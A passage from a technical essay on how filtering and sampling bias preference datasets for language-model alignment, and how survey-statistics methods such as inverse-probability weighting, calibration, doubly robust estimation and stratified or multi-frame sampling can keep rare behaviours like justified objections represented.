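Weighting restores the original ratio of ten plain scripts to every script with a warning. Objections remain absent because their probability of being kept was zero, and a weight of one divided by zero is undefined. The weights add up to 9,900, so a developer who knows that the model generated 10,000 responses can tell that 100 are not represented, but can't tell from the weights what annotators would have thought of them.

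### What a few heavy weights cost

Now suppose the filter keeps each objection with a probability of 2 percent, and two of the hundred get through. Each has a weight of 50, so the weighted shares match the original ones exactly, but those two objections have as much influence as 96 plain scripts.

The survey statistician Leslie Kish gave the usual measure of what this costs in precision. If the values are independent and have the same variance $\sigma^2$, the variance of a weighted average is $\sigma^2 \sum w_i^2 / (\sum w_i)^2$. An ordinary average of $m$ values has a variance of $\sigma^2/m$. The effective sample size is the $m$ that makes the two equal:

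$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2} = \frac{10{,}000^2}{8{,}640 \times 1.0417^2 + 450 \times 2^2 + 2 \times 50^2} \approx 6{,}180$$

The filter kept 9,092 responses, but the weighted data are only about as informative as 6,180 equally weighted ones. The two objections cause most of the loss. Without them, the effective sample size is about 8,770 out of 9,090.

Even 6,180 overstates how much evidence a developer has about objections, because it describes the precision of an average over all behaviours. The evidence about objections still comes from only two responses. If both were clumsily written, the weights would magnify the effect of annotators' dislike of the writing, and the model could learn to avoid objecting.

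The number of objections that get through also varies. If each of 100 objections has a 2 percent chance, none survives about 13 percent of the time, which makes the weighted count zero. Four or more survive about 14 percent of the time, which makes the weighted count at least 200, twice the true number.

### Weighting preference pairs

In preference data, the sampled unit is a pair. If $q_i$ is the inclusion probability of pair $i$ and $w_i = 1/q_i$, the weighted loss for a reward model is

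$$\mathcal{L}_w(\phi) = -\frac{1}{\sum_i w_i} \sum_i w_i \log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x_i, y_{w,i}) - r_\phi(x_i, y_{l,i})\big)$$

The same weights can multiply the DPO loss. If the filter keeps or drops each response independently at random, a pair's inclusion probability is the product of its two responses' probabilities. The weight is then 2.1 for a plain script paired with a warning, 52 for a plain script paired with an objection, and 2,500 for two objections. Pair weights therefore vary much more than response weights, so the effective sample size can fall much further.

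When one reward function explains every label and the model can represent it, weights just add noise. They help when the model has to compromise between conflicting labels. In the three-response example from Shirali and colleagues, halving the third response's share reordered the other two. Doubling the weight of each remaining copy of the third response restores the original ranking.

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, apply the same idea to a reward model that goes out of date. The reward model learns from responses by the starting policy $\pi_1$, but later has to score responses by a policy $\pi_{\text{new}}$ that training has changed. Their weight makes the old pairs represent the new policy:

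$$w = \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y_w \mid x)\; \pi_{\text{new}}(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_1(y_w \mid x)\; \pi_1(y_l \mid x)}$$

The numerator sets the target population, and the denominator corrects for how the pairs entered the dataset. These weights require $\pi_1$ to give some probability to every response that $\pi_{\text{new}}$ can produce. Language models meet this condition unless a top-p limit or a hard filter excludes some responses. Ackermann and colleagues' bound on the error grows in proportion to the largest weight. By that bound, a dataset with a largest weight of 50 could need 2,500 times as many labels as one with a largest weight of 1.

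In the experiments, the method retrained the reward model on the same labels between stages of reinforcement learning. With three stages, it raised a 1-billion-parameter model's win rate on summaries from 62.9 to 73.6 percent, as measured by a larger reward model in place of human judges. On a chatbot task, two models each gained about three points.

The weights may explain only a small part of these gains. To limit variance, Ackermann and colleagues raised each weight to the power 0.001, which turns even a weight of $e^{100}$ into about 1.1. They also changed the drift penalty to measure distance from the most recent policy. In a comparison with one training run per method, ordinary training reached 59.6 percent and the new penalty alone 67.5 percent. The full method reached 68.6 percent with two stages and 71.7 percent with three.

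Such strong flattening is used because weights based on the probability of a whole text can become extreme. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, had a model revise its answers after reading a critique, then trained it to give the revised answer without the critique. An exact correction would weight each revised answer by the ratio of its probability without the critique to its probability with it. This ratio is the product of the ratios for each token, so if the two probabilities differed by just 1 percent per token, always in the same direction, the weight for a 500-token answer could reach about 145. The researchers tried full weights, limited weights and no weights, and training was most stable and successful with no weights.

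Weighting by behaviour avoids this multiplication. A developer can count how many warnings passed the filter without knowing the probability of any particular wording.

### Trimming and calibration

Trimming caps the weights. With a cap of 10, the two objections in the alarm example have a combined weight of 20 instead of 100. The effective sample size rises from about 6,180 to 8,650, but the weighted share of objections falls from 1 percent to 0.2 percent. Trimming therefore takes the most weight from the behaviour that the filter removed most often, which the correction was supposed to restore.

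Calibration uses facts about the unfiltered responses to improve the weights. A classifier can count the objections among all 10,000 responses, even though annotators label only a fraction of them. Calibration then changes the initial weights as little as possible while making the weighted totals match the known ones:

$$\sum_{i \in s} w_i\, z_i = T$$

Here $z_i$ is a list of features, such as one indicator for each behaviour, and $T$ contains their totals before filtering. For behaviours that don't overlap, the solution multiplies each weight by the known total divided by the estimated total. If four objections passed the filter, their initial weights of 50 would represent 200 objections, and calibration would reduce each weight to 25 to match the known total of 100. If only one passed, its weight would rise to 100.

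The features can also include the type of prompt. This would help if the filter removed responses with warnings mostly for questions about medicine and rarely for questions about cooking.

No weight can turn zero objections into a hundred. Statisticians sometimes merge an empty group with a similar one. Here, that would mean giving each of the 450 warnings a weight of about 2.2 so that they represent 1,000 cautious responses. The total would be right, but the developer would be assuming that annotators feel the same about a script with a warning as about a refusal to supply the script.

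### Combining weights with a preference model

A developer could also train a preference model to predict the missing labels. The predictions cover every response, but they may be wrong. Doubly robust estimation combines the predictions with the weights and, given enough data, gives the right answer if either is correct.

Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models*, use this approach to estimate how often annotators would prefer a new policy's responses to the reference policy's. Their method has three steps:

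1. A preference model $\hat{g}$ predicts how the new policy's responses would fare against the responses in the dataset.
2. For each labelled pair, the method subtracts the predicted chance that the first response wins from the label $Z$, which is 1 if it won and 0 if it lost. The difference is the residual.
3. The method weights the residuals by how much more probable each response is under the new policy than under the reference policy, and adds their average to the prediction.

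For a pair $(y_1, y_2)$, the correction is

$$\frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{\pi(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)} - \frac{\pi(y_2 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)}\right]\big(Z - \hat{g}(x, y_1, y_2)\big)$$

Suppose the reference policy objects to the alarm request 1 percent of the time, the new policy objects half the time, and annotators prefer an objection to a script 88 percent of the time. The new policy should win 68.6 percent of comparisons against the reference policy. A preference model that scores all responses equally predicts 50 percent. But each objection in the dataset gets a weight of $0.5/0.01 = 50$, and the weighted residuals add the missing 18.6 points.

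If the preference model is right, the residuals average to zero, so wrong weights don't bias the estimate. The estimate is also unbiased if only the weights are right, because the residuals then cancel the preference model's errors. When both are slightly wrong, the bias depends on the product of the two errors, so it can still be small.

Xu and colleagues checked this on a task of writing positive film reviews, where the true win rate was 68.1 percent. They replaced the preference model with random numbers, used the wrong reference policy, or did both. Across 500 simulations, the estimates stayed far from the true rate only when both the preference model and the reference policy were wrong.

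The guarantee assumes that the ratio of the new policy's probability to the reference policy's never exceeds a fixed limit. If a filter removed every objection, each labelled pair would contain two scripts, so no residual would involve an objection. The estimate in the example would then stay at 50 percent however many labels the developer collected. For training, the method also caps very large ratios. In the example, a cap of 5 would leave the estimate at about 52 percent, even though the dataset contained objections.

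Xu and colleagues used the method to train summarisation models, and GPT-4o preferred these models' summaries to those of seven DPO variants in 57.5 to 98.5 percent of comparisons. On Anthropic's dialogue data, the version with a Bradley-Terry preference model beat PPO in 57 percent of comparisons and did about as well as DPO. These tests measured overall preference, so they don't show whether the method protects rare behaviours.

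### Known filters and hard thresholds

Weights can fail badly when the analyst doesn't know why responses were selected. GLM-5.3's success rate was 50.7 percent on all of Pan and Pan's reasoning tasks and 58.1 percent on those it first answered correctly. Pan and Pan tried to close this gap with weights. The model tended to make more mistakes on tasks with more editable operations, so they estimated the chance of a correct answer from the number of operations and weighted each selected task by the inverse of that chance.

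The weighted success rate was still 56.4 percent, so weighting removed only 23 percent of the gap. Calculating a separate rate for each number of operations removed 34 percent. Even among tasks with the same number of operations, those that the model answered correctly differed from the others. The weights had seemed unproblematic because none was above 3.83 and the effective sample size was 472 out of 515 selected tasks, but effective sample size measures lost precision and can't detect this difference.

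A developer who applies a likelihood filter knows the rule and doesn't need to estimate inclusion probabilities from indirect evidence. But this helps little with a hard threshold. Once the model has generated a response, a fixed perplexity cap keeps it with probability one or zero, so every kept response has a weight of one and the removed responses have no weight.

The keep rates of 96, 50 and 0 percent in the alarm example apply to whole groups of responses. Suppose a perplexity cap kept the 450 warnings with familiar wording and removed the 450 with unfamiliar wording. Giving each kept warning a weight of 2 makes up for the removed ones only if annotators would judge both kinds alike. Pan and Pan's weights relied on the same kind of assumption about tasks with equal numbers of operations, and that assumption was false.

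To obtain true inverse-probability weights, the developer has to make the filter partly random. For instance, it could keep every response under the cap and a random one in fifty of those above it. Each response kept from above the cap would then have a weight of 50, and the developer would not have to assume anything about how wording affects preferences.

Weights are also not enough if something unrecorded affects both selection and the label, as in the earlier example of feedback from irritated users. The developer then needs to model selection and preference together, as Heckman's model does. Such a model is most reliable when some factor changes who responds without changing what they prefer. The developer of a chat product could create such a factor by randomly varying how prominently the feedback request is displayed.

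### Weights that favour probable responses

Some weighting methods pull in the opposite direction from a correction for rare behaviours. Zhou, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *WPO*, wanted to make preference data from other models resemble data from the model in training. They imagined using the dataset as a lookup table. The current policy would generate pairs of responses at random, and any pair found in the table would receive its label, while the rest would be discarded. After many attempts, each labelled pair would appear in proportion to

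$$\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)\; \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)$$

WPO multiplies each pair's DPO loss by this product instead of sampling, and recalculates the product as the policy changes. The weighted pairs are therefore meant to represent the current policy's output, where a rare behaviour is supposed to stay rare. Taken literally, the formula would give the rare 200-token refusal from the earlier example about 1/8,100 of the weight of a usual answer.

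The actual weights are much milder, because Zhou and colleagues average the log-probability over tokens. A response's basic weight is then one divided by its perplexity, which makes WPO a gradual version of a perplexity filter. The 200-token refusal has 96 percent of the usual answer's weight, the 20-token refusal 64 percent, and the helpful answer in an unfamiliar dialect 61 percent. By default, WPO also adjusts for how predictable the text is at each point, so that the policy's own samples have weights close to one.

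Ackermann and colleagues point out that WPO uses the policy's probability without dividing by the probability under the model that generated the data. The reweighted data matches the current policy only if that model was equally likely to produce every response, which isn't true of any real language model.

WPO has nevertheless improved general quality. Zhou and colleagues trained on UltraFeedback pairs and measured win rates against GPT-4 Turbo, correcting for length and averaging five runs. WPO reached 24.4 percent to DPO's 20.6 percent with a Mistral model, and 33.8 percent to DPO's 28.2 percent with Llama 3 Instruct. When the data included the models' own responses, WPO led DPO by 4.1 points with Mistral, about the same as before, but by only 1.6 points with Llama 3.

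Ackermann and colleagues compared WPO and DPO on responses from the starting model itself, where there was less mismatch to correct. WPO did better in three of six comparisons and worse in the other three.

WPO also doesn't fix DPO's displacement problem, because it changes how much each pair contributes but keeps DPO's relative loss (*Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?*, 2026).

### Weights that favour unusual responses

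A rare good response may need extra weight even after the model has produced it. In *Rewarding the Unlikely*, He, Fried and Welleck (2025) used GRPO to train a model to write mathematical proofs, sampling 32 attempts per problem and checking them with the proof assistant Lean. Ordinary GRPO mostly reinforced correct proofs that were already probable, while the least probable correct proofs almost never became more likely.

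Their remedy, the unlikeliness reward, ranks the $G$ attempts from most probable (rank 1) to least probable (rank $G$) and gives attempt $i$ the reward

$$r_i = R(x, y_i)\left(1 - 0.25\,\frac{G - \text{rank}(y_i)}{G}\right)$$

where $R$ is 1 for a correct proof and 0 for an incorrect one. With 32 attempts, a correct proof earns 0.76 if it is the most probable and 1 if it is the least probable. GRPO compares each reward with the group's average, so this modest difference can have a large effect. If only the least probable of the 32 proofs is wrong, the average is about 0.85, and training makes the most probable proof less likely even though it is correct.

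During training, the model solved 8,065 of 9,600 problems with the unlikeliness reward and 7,860 with ordinary GRPO. Without any training, it would have solved 7,707. But the run with the unlikeliness reward also made two passes over each batch instead of one and used a stronger drift penalty. Those two changes alone raised the total to 8,008, so the reward itself added only 57 problems. The reward also slightly lowered the success rate when the model had only one or two attempts, which is usually all it gets when someone asks a chatbot a question.

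The unlikeliness reward is safe in mathematics because a false proof receives no reward, however unusual it is. To use it in conversation, a developer would need a judge that could reliably tell a justified objection from an unhelpful one. The method also rewards only responses that the model samples. If each response has a 1 percent chance of containing an objection, a set of 32 responses will contain none about 72 percent of the time.

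Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, give more weight to responses that differ from the others, whatever their probability. They represent each response as a point in a space where similar responses lie close together. A response's weight is the share of the space closer to it than to any other response in the dataset, and a pair's weight is the product of its two responses' weights. Near-duplicates therefore split the weight of a region between them.

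In one illustration, three responses lie at corners of a square and have weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. When a close copy of the third response is added, the first two have weights of 0.34 and 0.24, and the third and its copy share 0.42. Procaccia and colleagues proved that, with enough comparisons between every pair of responses, a sufficiently close copy has almost no effect on the learned rewards, a guarantee that standard reward learning lacks.

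The researchers also tested the method on answers to the prompt "Describe Paris", with a language model playing three types of annotator who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. Under standard training, adding near-duplicates changed the topic with the highest reward from romance to art, while the weighted rewards stayed about the same. The test used only one prompt and a dataset designed to demonstrate the problem, so it doesn't show how often duplicates matter in practice.

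For the alarm prompt, if 99 similar scripts occupied half the space and one objection occupied the other half, the objection would have 99 times the weight of each script. The effective sample size would be about 4 out of 100. An incoherent response would also lie far from the scripts and receive a large weight, so the method needs a quality check that doesn't depend on likelihood.

The table shows how much weight each method would give an objection relative to a plain script. The figures are illustrative and depend on the assumptions in the second column.

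| Method | Assumption | Weight of an objection relative to a script |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse-probability weights | The filter keeps 2% of objections and 96% of scripts | 48 |
| WPO, basic weights | Both have 200 tokens, and only the opening of the objection is improbable | 0.96 |
| Unlikeliness reward | A judge accepts both, and they are the least and most probable of 32 | 1.3 |
| Clone-robust weights | One objection and 99 similar scripts each fill half the space | 99 |

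If a filter removes the objection, clone-robust weights assign its region of the response space to the closest remaining response, perhaps a script with a warning. Procaccia and colleagues show that their loss approximates the loss over the whole space by using the nearest available response for every missing one. Annotators' opinions of the warning would then be used in place of their opinions of the objection. The weights would still add up to one, and nothing would show that a response was missing.

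## Sampling designs that include rare behaviours

Weights can't restore a behaviour that never entered the dataset, so the developer has to collect examples of it. Survey statisticians face a similar task when they study people with an uncommon illness. No complete list of the group exists, and an ordinary random sample would contain few of its members. *Sampling Rare Populations* (Kalton and Anderson, 1986) reviews designs for groups that make up a tenth, a thousandth or even less of a population.

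*Methods for oversampling rare subpopulations in social surveys* points out that oversampling a group is fairly easy when the sampling frame shows who belongs to it and much harder otherwise. Preference data includes both cases. A developer knows which prompts concern alarms before generating any responses, but learns whether a response contains an objection only after the model has written it.

### Separate thresholds and quotas for each behaviour

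Stratified sampling divides a population into groups, called strata, and draws a separate sample from each. Disproportionate stratification samples some strata at a higher rate than others. To estimate an overall average as precisely as possible with a given number of units, Neyman allocation, named after the statistician Jerzy Neyman, sets the sample size in stratum $h$ to

$$n_h \propto W_h S_h$$

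where $W_h$ is the stratum's share of the population and $S_h$ is the standard deviation within it. If units in some strata cost more than others, the formula also divides by the square root of the cost per unit.

Neyman allocation doesn't by itself ensure enough samples of a rare behaviour. If objections to silencing the chlorine alarm make up 1 percent of responses and their rewards vary as much as those of scripts, only 10 of 1,000 samples would be objections. That works well for estimating the model's average reward. But training depends on the difference in reward between objections and scripts, and equal samples measure that difference best. If each measured reward has a standard deviation of one point, the standard error of the difference is 0.32 with 10 objections and 990 scripts, and 0.06 with 500 of each.

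A pipeline can set a separate likelihood threshold for each behaviour, much as Kutalev and Markoff used a different perplexity threshold for each task type. A cap at the 95th percentile of perplexity for the model's own objections would keep about 95 percent of them, even if they are usually short and therefore have higher perplexity than scripts. Calculating the cap takes a reasonable number of examples, and a model that objects once in 100 responses has to write about 10,000 responses to provide 100 objections. The cap would still remove objections in unfamiliar wording.

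A quota directly sets how many pairs of a given kind the dataset includes, for example 200 that compare an objection with a script. If annotators prefer the objection 88 percent of the time, those pairs estimate its two-point advantage with a standard error of about 0.22. The developer should fill the quota at random. Drawing 200 pairs this way from 800 available gives each a known inclusion probability of one in four, whereas taking the first 200 that look suitable leaves the probabilities unknown.

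The developer can also oversample kinds of prompt. Kalton and Anderson show that this helps a lot only if the rare group is common in the oversampled strata and few of its members are elsewhere. In one of their examples, the rare group makes up 5 percent of the population, and researchers can identify a tenth of the population where it is more common:

- If the group makes up 20 percent of that tenth, 40 percent of its members are there. The best sampling rates reduce the variance of the group's estimated average by 13 percent.
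- If it makes up 40 percent of that tenth, 80 percent of its members are there, and the variance falls by half.

The second figure drops from 50 to 24 percent if a full interview costs ten times as much as finding out that someone isn't in the group. Oversampling prompts about industrial alarms would therefore work well if most justified objections occur in response to those prompts, but not if they are spread thinly over ordinary requests.

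### Cheap screening before costly annotation

Two-phase sampling takes a cheap measurement of a large sample, then an expensive one of part of that sample. Kalton and Anderson describe a survey of neurological disorders in a rural American county, in which a household questionnaire identified the people a neurologist should examine. In a preference pipeline, a classifier can screen every candidate response and send the likely objections to human annotators.

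Kalton and Anderson report two rules of thumb from the statistician W. Edwards Deming. One is that the second measurement should cost at least six times as much as the first, and preferably forty times or more. Human labels should easily meet this condition if the classifier is cheap. The other is that the members the screening misses should make up a share less than a quarter as large as the whole group's share of the population. If 1 percent of responses are objections, missed objections should make up less than about 0.25 percent.

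Suppose a model writes 100,000 responses, including 1,000 objections. The classifier flags 800 of the objections and, by mistake, 990 other responses. The developer can then find most of the objections by checking only 1,790 responses. But the other 200 objections are among the 98,210 unflagged responses, so the classifier misses a fifth of all objections even though it is wrong about only 0.2 percent of the responses it leaves unflagged.

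A random check of 1,000 unflagged responses would find about two missed objections, which gives an estimate of roughly 200 in total, with a standard error of 140. Checking 5,000 would reduce the standard error to about 60. The missed objections matter most if they differ from the flagged ones, perhaps because they are more polite and therefore harder to recognise. A looser first test helps with this. In a study of deafness in children, researchers used a less strict definition of hearing loss for the home test than for the later laboratory test. A classifier could similarly flag any response that hesitates or asks a question, and leave the final decision to people.

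The classifier may also fail on the material that matters. Lyu and Rahmani (2026), in *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations*, had Llama 3.3 70B classify 200 prompts by topic and by what the user wanted. For eight prompts, it replied with a refusal or an offer of support instead of a usable classification. All eight were among the 22 harmful prompts about self-harm. A pipeline that dropped failed classifications would have lost more than a third of that group, so a developer should have a person review such failures.

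### A second source of candidates

When the usual sampling frame barely covers a group, researchers can use a multiple-frame survey, which draws independent samples from two or more frames that together cover the population. *Multiple-frame surveys for a multiple-data-source world* (Lohr, 2021) describes a 1997 survey of American families. Telephone interviews were cheap, but about 20 percent of families in poverty had no telephone, so the researchers added a door-to-door sample of homes without telephones. Only 1,488 of the 44,461 households came from that sample, but including them raised the estimated share of children in low-income households by about 3.6 percentage points.

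The statistician H. O. Hartley worked out in 1962 how to combine such samples when some units are in both frames. His estimate of a population total is

$$\hat{Y} = \hat{Y}_{A} + \hat{Y}_{B} + \theta\, \hat{Y}_{AB}^{(A)} + (1 - \theta)\, \hat{Y}_{AB}^{(B)}$$

The first two terms cover units found only in frame $A$ or only in frame $B$. The other two each estimate the total for units in both frames, one from each sample. The number $\theta$ divides the weight between them so that these units don't count twice, and Hartley chose it to minimise the variance.

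In a preference pipeline, the first sampling frame is the policy's ordinary output. The second could be output from the same model with an added instruction, output from other models, or responses written by people. Asking one model for several diverse answers, as Zhang and colleagues did, is a low-effort version of this.

Language models offer an advantage that surveys lack, because a developer with access to a model's weights can calculate its probability of writing any given response. Suppose the policy $\pi$ writes $n_A$ responses to a prompt and a second model $q$ writes $n_B$. To make the combined sample represent the policy's own output, each response $y$ gets the weight

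$$w(y) = \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{n_A\, \pi(y \mid x) + n_B\, q(y \mid x)}$$

The denominator is the expected number of times the two sources together produce $y$. Lohr describes a similar estimator and notes that using it requires knowing each unit's inclusion probability in every frame, including frames that didn't supply that unit.

Suppose the policy objects 1 percent of the time, and the same model objects 60 percent of the time when told to be cautious. With 1,000 responses from each, about 610 of the 2,000 candidates are objections. To describe current behaviour, researchers can weight the responses so that objections count for 1 percent of the total, while the unweighted data provide plenty of comparisons for training. Nobody can calculate the probability that a person would write a particular response, so human-written candidates allow only rougher weights, such as one for each behaviour.

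In the families survey, interviewers screened telephone owners out of the door-to-door sample to avoid paying twice to cover the same group. A preference dataset shouldn't divide its sources this way. If every script came from the policy and every objection from another model, a reward model could learn to recognise the writer instead of the behaviour. Both sources should therefore supply both behaviours, and annotators shouldn't know which source wrote a response.

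When a developer collects candidate responses for a list of behaviours, a random sample of the policy's ordinary responses can still reveal behaviours that nobody thought to list. Researchers used a similar method for a study in Washington in the 1960s. They compiled a list of deaf people from schools, agencies and organisations, then sampled one in 120 of the wider population to look for people missing from the list.

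### A safety dataset with its selection recorded

Lyu and Rahmani built a safety dataset from deliberately varied candidates. They ran a 9-billion-parameter model on 3,020 prompts, each with three instructions that asked for direct, cautious or strongly restrictive responses, to produce 9,060 candidates. A language model then recorded simple facts about each prompt and response, such as whether the user wanted step-by-step instructions and whether the response refused. Eight fixed rules turned these facts into a verdict, and a ranking of the verdicts decided which response won.

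The final selection started with 481 pairs. Removing 11 ties and five pairs containing a response that no rule covered left 465. In 373 of these, a helpful answer beat an unjustified refusal, and in 90, a justified refusal beat a harmful answer. The dataset therefore contains both refusals that training should encourage and refusals it should discourage.

Anyone with the records can recompute each label and see why a pair dropped out. But Lyu and Rahmani stress that the 481 pairs were not a random sample of the candidates. They came only from prompts where both the rules and an AI judge could produce a usable pair, and the researchers then reduced some groups to match the number the judge would have supplied. The pairs' inclusion probabilities are unknown, so nobody can weight the pairs to represent all 9,060 candidates.

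The recorded facts can also be wrong. When the same language model judged 443 of the pairs directly, it chose the opposite of the rules' label on 93 of them. After training on the 465 pairs, a 12-billion-parameter model refused 85 percent of toxic prompts and 41 percent of harmless prompts that resembled unsafe ones. Lyu and Rahmani note that these rates don't show an improvement.

### Follow-up around rare finds

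In adaptive cluster sampling, researchers use early finds to decide where to look next. *Stratified Adaptive Cluster Sampling* (Thompson, 1989) describes a version in which they start with a stratified sample and add the neighbours of any unit that meets a condition. In a survey of animals, they might search around each site where they found many animals. *Adaptive Cluster Sampling* (Thompson, 1989) calls such designs extremely effective for populations that are both rare and clustered.

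Rare behaviours can be clustered too. Take the earlier example in which 100 of 10,000 prompts have a 10 percent chance of an objection and the rest have none. Four candidates per prompt yield about 40 objections, from 34 prompts. If the developer generates 100 more candidates for each of those 34 prompts, the extra 3,400 responses contain about 340 objections. If the 3,400 responses were spread evenly over all the prompts, they would contain three or four. Generating more candidates for similar prompts could also find objections from some of the other 66.

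The follow-up biases simple averages, because objections make up 0.1 percent of the model's responses in this example but 0.9 percent of the enlarged sample. Thompson gives estimators that correct for this. The simplest solution is to estimate the rate of objections from the first 40,000 responses alone and use the follow-up only to build comparisons.

The rule for adding neighbours must be fixed in advance. Snowball sampling, in which members of a group lead researchers to other members, can find people just as fast, but Kalton and Anderson warn that it overrepresents well-connected people and usually provides no selection probabilities to correct for this. A team that keeps trying prompts until it has enough striking examples has the same problem.

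Some behaviours are so rare that sampling is unlikely to produce even one example. In multilevel splitting, researchers repeatedly keep the cases closest to the rare event, generate new cases like them, and set a stricter threshold for the next step. If each step keeps a tenth of the cases, six steps are enough to reach an event with a probability of one in a million. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, used a version of this method to estimate how often random inputs would make a model produce a particular token.

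Their method beat the best earlier one on models with one and four layers when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally. The earlier method could do better when underestimates counted much more, because it tended to overestimate. These models are much smaller than a modern chatbot, so the method's value for whole responses is uncertain.

### Harmful answers that appear once in thousands

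In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) show how much ordinary sampling can miss and how to oversample rare behaviours while still estimating their true rate. They gave five safety-trained models 313 harmful requests, without trying to bypass the safety training. They first collected one greedy response to each request, always taking the most probable next token, and then 10,000 random samples. The table shows the share of requests that drew at least one harmful answer.

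| Model | One greedy response | 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

An automatic judge labelled which answers were harmful, and even rare mistakes add up over 10,000 samples per request. If it wrongly flagged one harmless response in 10,000, about 63 percent of requests would have at least one false alarm. But it flagged only 17.9 percent of requests for OLMo 3, so its false alarm rate on that model's responses was at most about one in 50,000. False alarms are therefore unlikely to explain most of the 74 percent for Llama 3.1 8B, unless that model's responses were much harder to judge.

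Drawing 10,000 responses to every request is expensive. Angell and colleagues instead sampled from a version of each model that they had made more prone to harmful answers. They then weighted each response back to the original model $\pi$ from the modified model $q$:

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{\pi(y_i \mid x)}{q(y_i \mid x)}\, h(y_i)$$

Here $k$ is the number of responses, and $h$ is 1 for a harmful response and 0 otherwise. Suppose the original model gives a harmful response once in 10,000 times and the modified one does so 20 percent of the time. Of 500 responses from the modified model, about 100 are harmful. If each of these is 2,000 times less probable under the original model than under the modified one, it gets a weight of 0.0005, and the estimate is $100 \times 0.0005 / 500 = 0.0001$. By contrast, 500 responses from the original model would include no harmful response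 95 percent of the time.

These weights, like others of this kind, require that the modified model can produce every response the original can. Angell and colleagues ensured this by mixing in some of the original model's probabilities, and they kept the two models similar to avoid extreme weights. Their estimates then matched those from brute-force sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer responses. The method also worked on sycophancy and made-up facts, and its advantage was greatest for the rarest behaviours.

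The researchers also had another model reword each request 25 times without trying to get around the safety training. Rewording one request raised Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful answer from about one in a million to 19 percent. A dataset with many responses to one wording can therefore miss a behaviour that is common under another.

Angell and colleagues measured rates and did not train on the responses, but their approach could also supply harmful answers, with known inclusion probabilities, to use as rejected responses. A version of the model that is more likely to object could supply objections in the same way. Both uses require access to the model's weights, which its developer has.

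### Forecasting which behaviours will matter

A small pilot can also help a developer decide which behaviours need a quota. Jones and colleagues forecast how likely the most susceptible prompt among many thousands is to draw out a given behaviour. Let $Q(n)$ be the probability that only one prompt in $n$ exceeds. They found that for large $n$,

$$-\log\big(-\log Q(n)\big)$$

rises roughly in a straight line with $\log n$. They fitted the line to the ten highest probabilities in a small test set and extended it.

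Suppose one prompt in 100 produces the behaviour with probability above 0.0003 (about $e^{-8}$), and one in 1,000 with probability above 0.018 (about $e^{-4}$). If the exponent keeps halving with each tenfold increase in prompts, the forecast is that one prompt in 10,000 will have a probability above 0.14, and one in 100,000 above 0.37. A behaviour that looked negligible in the pilot would be quite likely on a few prompts after release.

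In tests on requests for dangerous information, forecasts that extrapolated from 900 prompts to 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true value 86 percent of the time. Over a wider range of test sizes, this fell to 72 percent. The method underestimated the true value in 34 percent of cases, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method.

The forecasts assume that users will send the same kinds of prompts as in the pilot. They also use only ten prompts, so they can vary a lot from one pilot to another. Most of the experiments on dangerous information measured the probability of a particular text or keyword, which takes less work than checking whether whole responses are harmful. The estimates by Angell and colleagues could replace that shortcut. They used 30 percent of their reworded requests to predict the highest risks among the other 70 percent, and the predictions were close.

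### Pairs written to fill a gap

A developer can also write the missing comparison as a counterfactual pair, in which two responses differ mainly in one feature, such as the presence of a warning. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) used a related method in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* to stop reward models from favouring long, list-like, jargon-filled, sycophantic or vague answers. They took pairs in which neither response had the unwanted feature, had GPT-4o rewrite the rejected response to add it, and automatically kept the original chosen response as the preferred one.

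After this training, the reward models disagreed with the majority of human judges on 32.5 percent of test pairs, down from 39.4 percent. The rate fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but rose from 40.6 to 44.4 percent for sycophancy and from 12.6 to 17.3 percent for lists. The models had favoured sycophancy and lists no more than people did, so training on pairs that always penalised these features made the models favour them less than people did.

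A developer who writes pairs in which the objection always wins could make the same mistake. Annotators should label the new pairs, and the prompts should include some where an objection is out of place.

The rewriting can also leave traces of the rewriting model's style. Bharadwaj and colleagues rewrote a response to add a feature, then rewrote the result to remove it. They compared the two rewrites, which both had GPT-4o's style and differed mainly in the feature. For the alarm prompt, this would work well for comparing a script that includes a warning with one that doesn't. It would work less well for an objection, which has to leave out the script and so differs in much more than one feature.

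### Whether the added responses train badly

Most of these additions are off-policy, and off-policy pairs gave worse results in several of the experiments described earlier. The developer should first check whether a response's source predicts its label. If a simple classifier can identify the chosen response from style alone, the pairs need rebalancing.

The policy itself is often the best second source of responses, because an added instruction can change its behaviour while keeping much of its style. The diverse candidates in Zhang and colleagues' experiments came from a single model and worked well as training data. Liu and colleagues' results suggest that when a behaviour is very rare, the developer can also fine-tune the model on examples of it before sampling.

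Mixing the new pairs with ordinary ones limits how much the new pairs shift the data. Bharadwaj and colleagues added ordinary examples from a public collection of chatbot comparisons, and their reward models' general accuracy hardly changed. This result doesn't show how much of that stability came from the mixing.

A theoretical argument also supports carefully chosen off-policy data. Kim and colleagues' analysis favours repeated on-policy rounds, but they also propose a sampler that selects comparisons before training. It uses a form of G-optimal design, which in classical statistics chooses observations to minimise the largest uncertainty in any prediction. Under their assumptions, including a reward that is a weighted sum of known features, training needs only two rounds and no longer depends on how well the original model covers the target. In practice, developers don't know the right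 features in advance, but behaviour classes could serve as a rough substitute.

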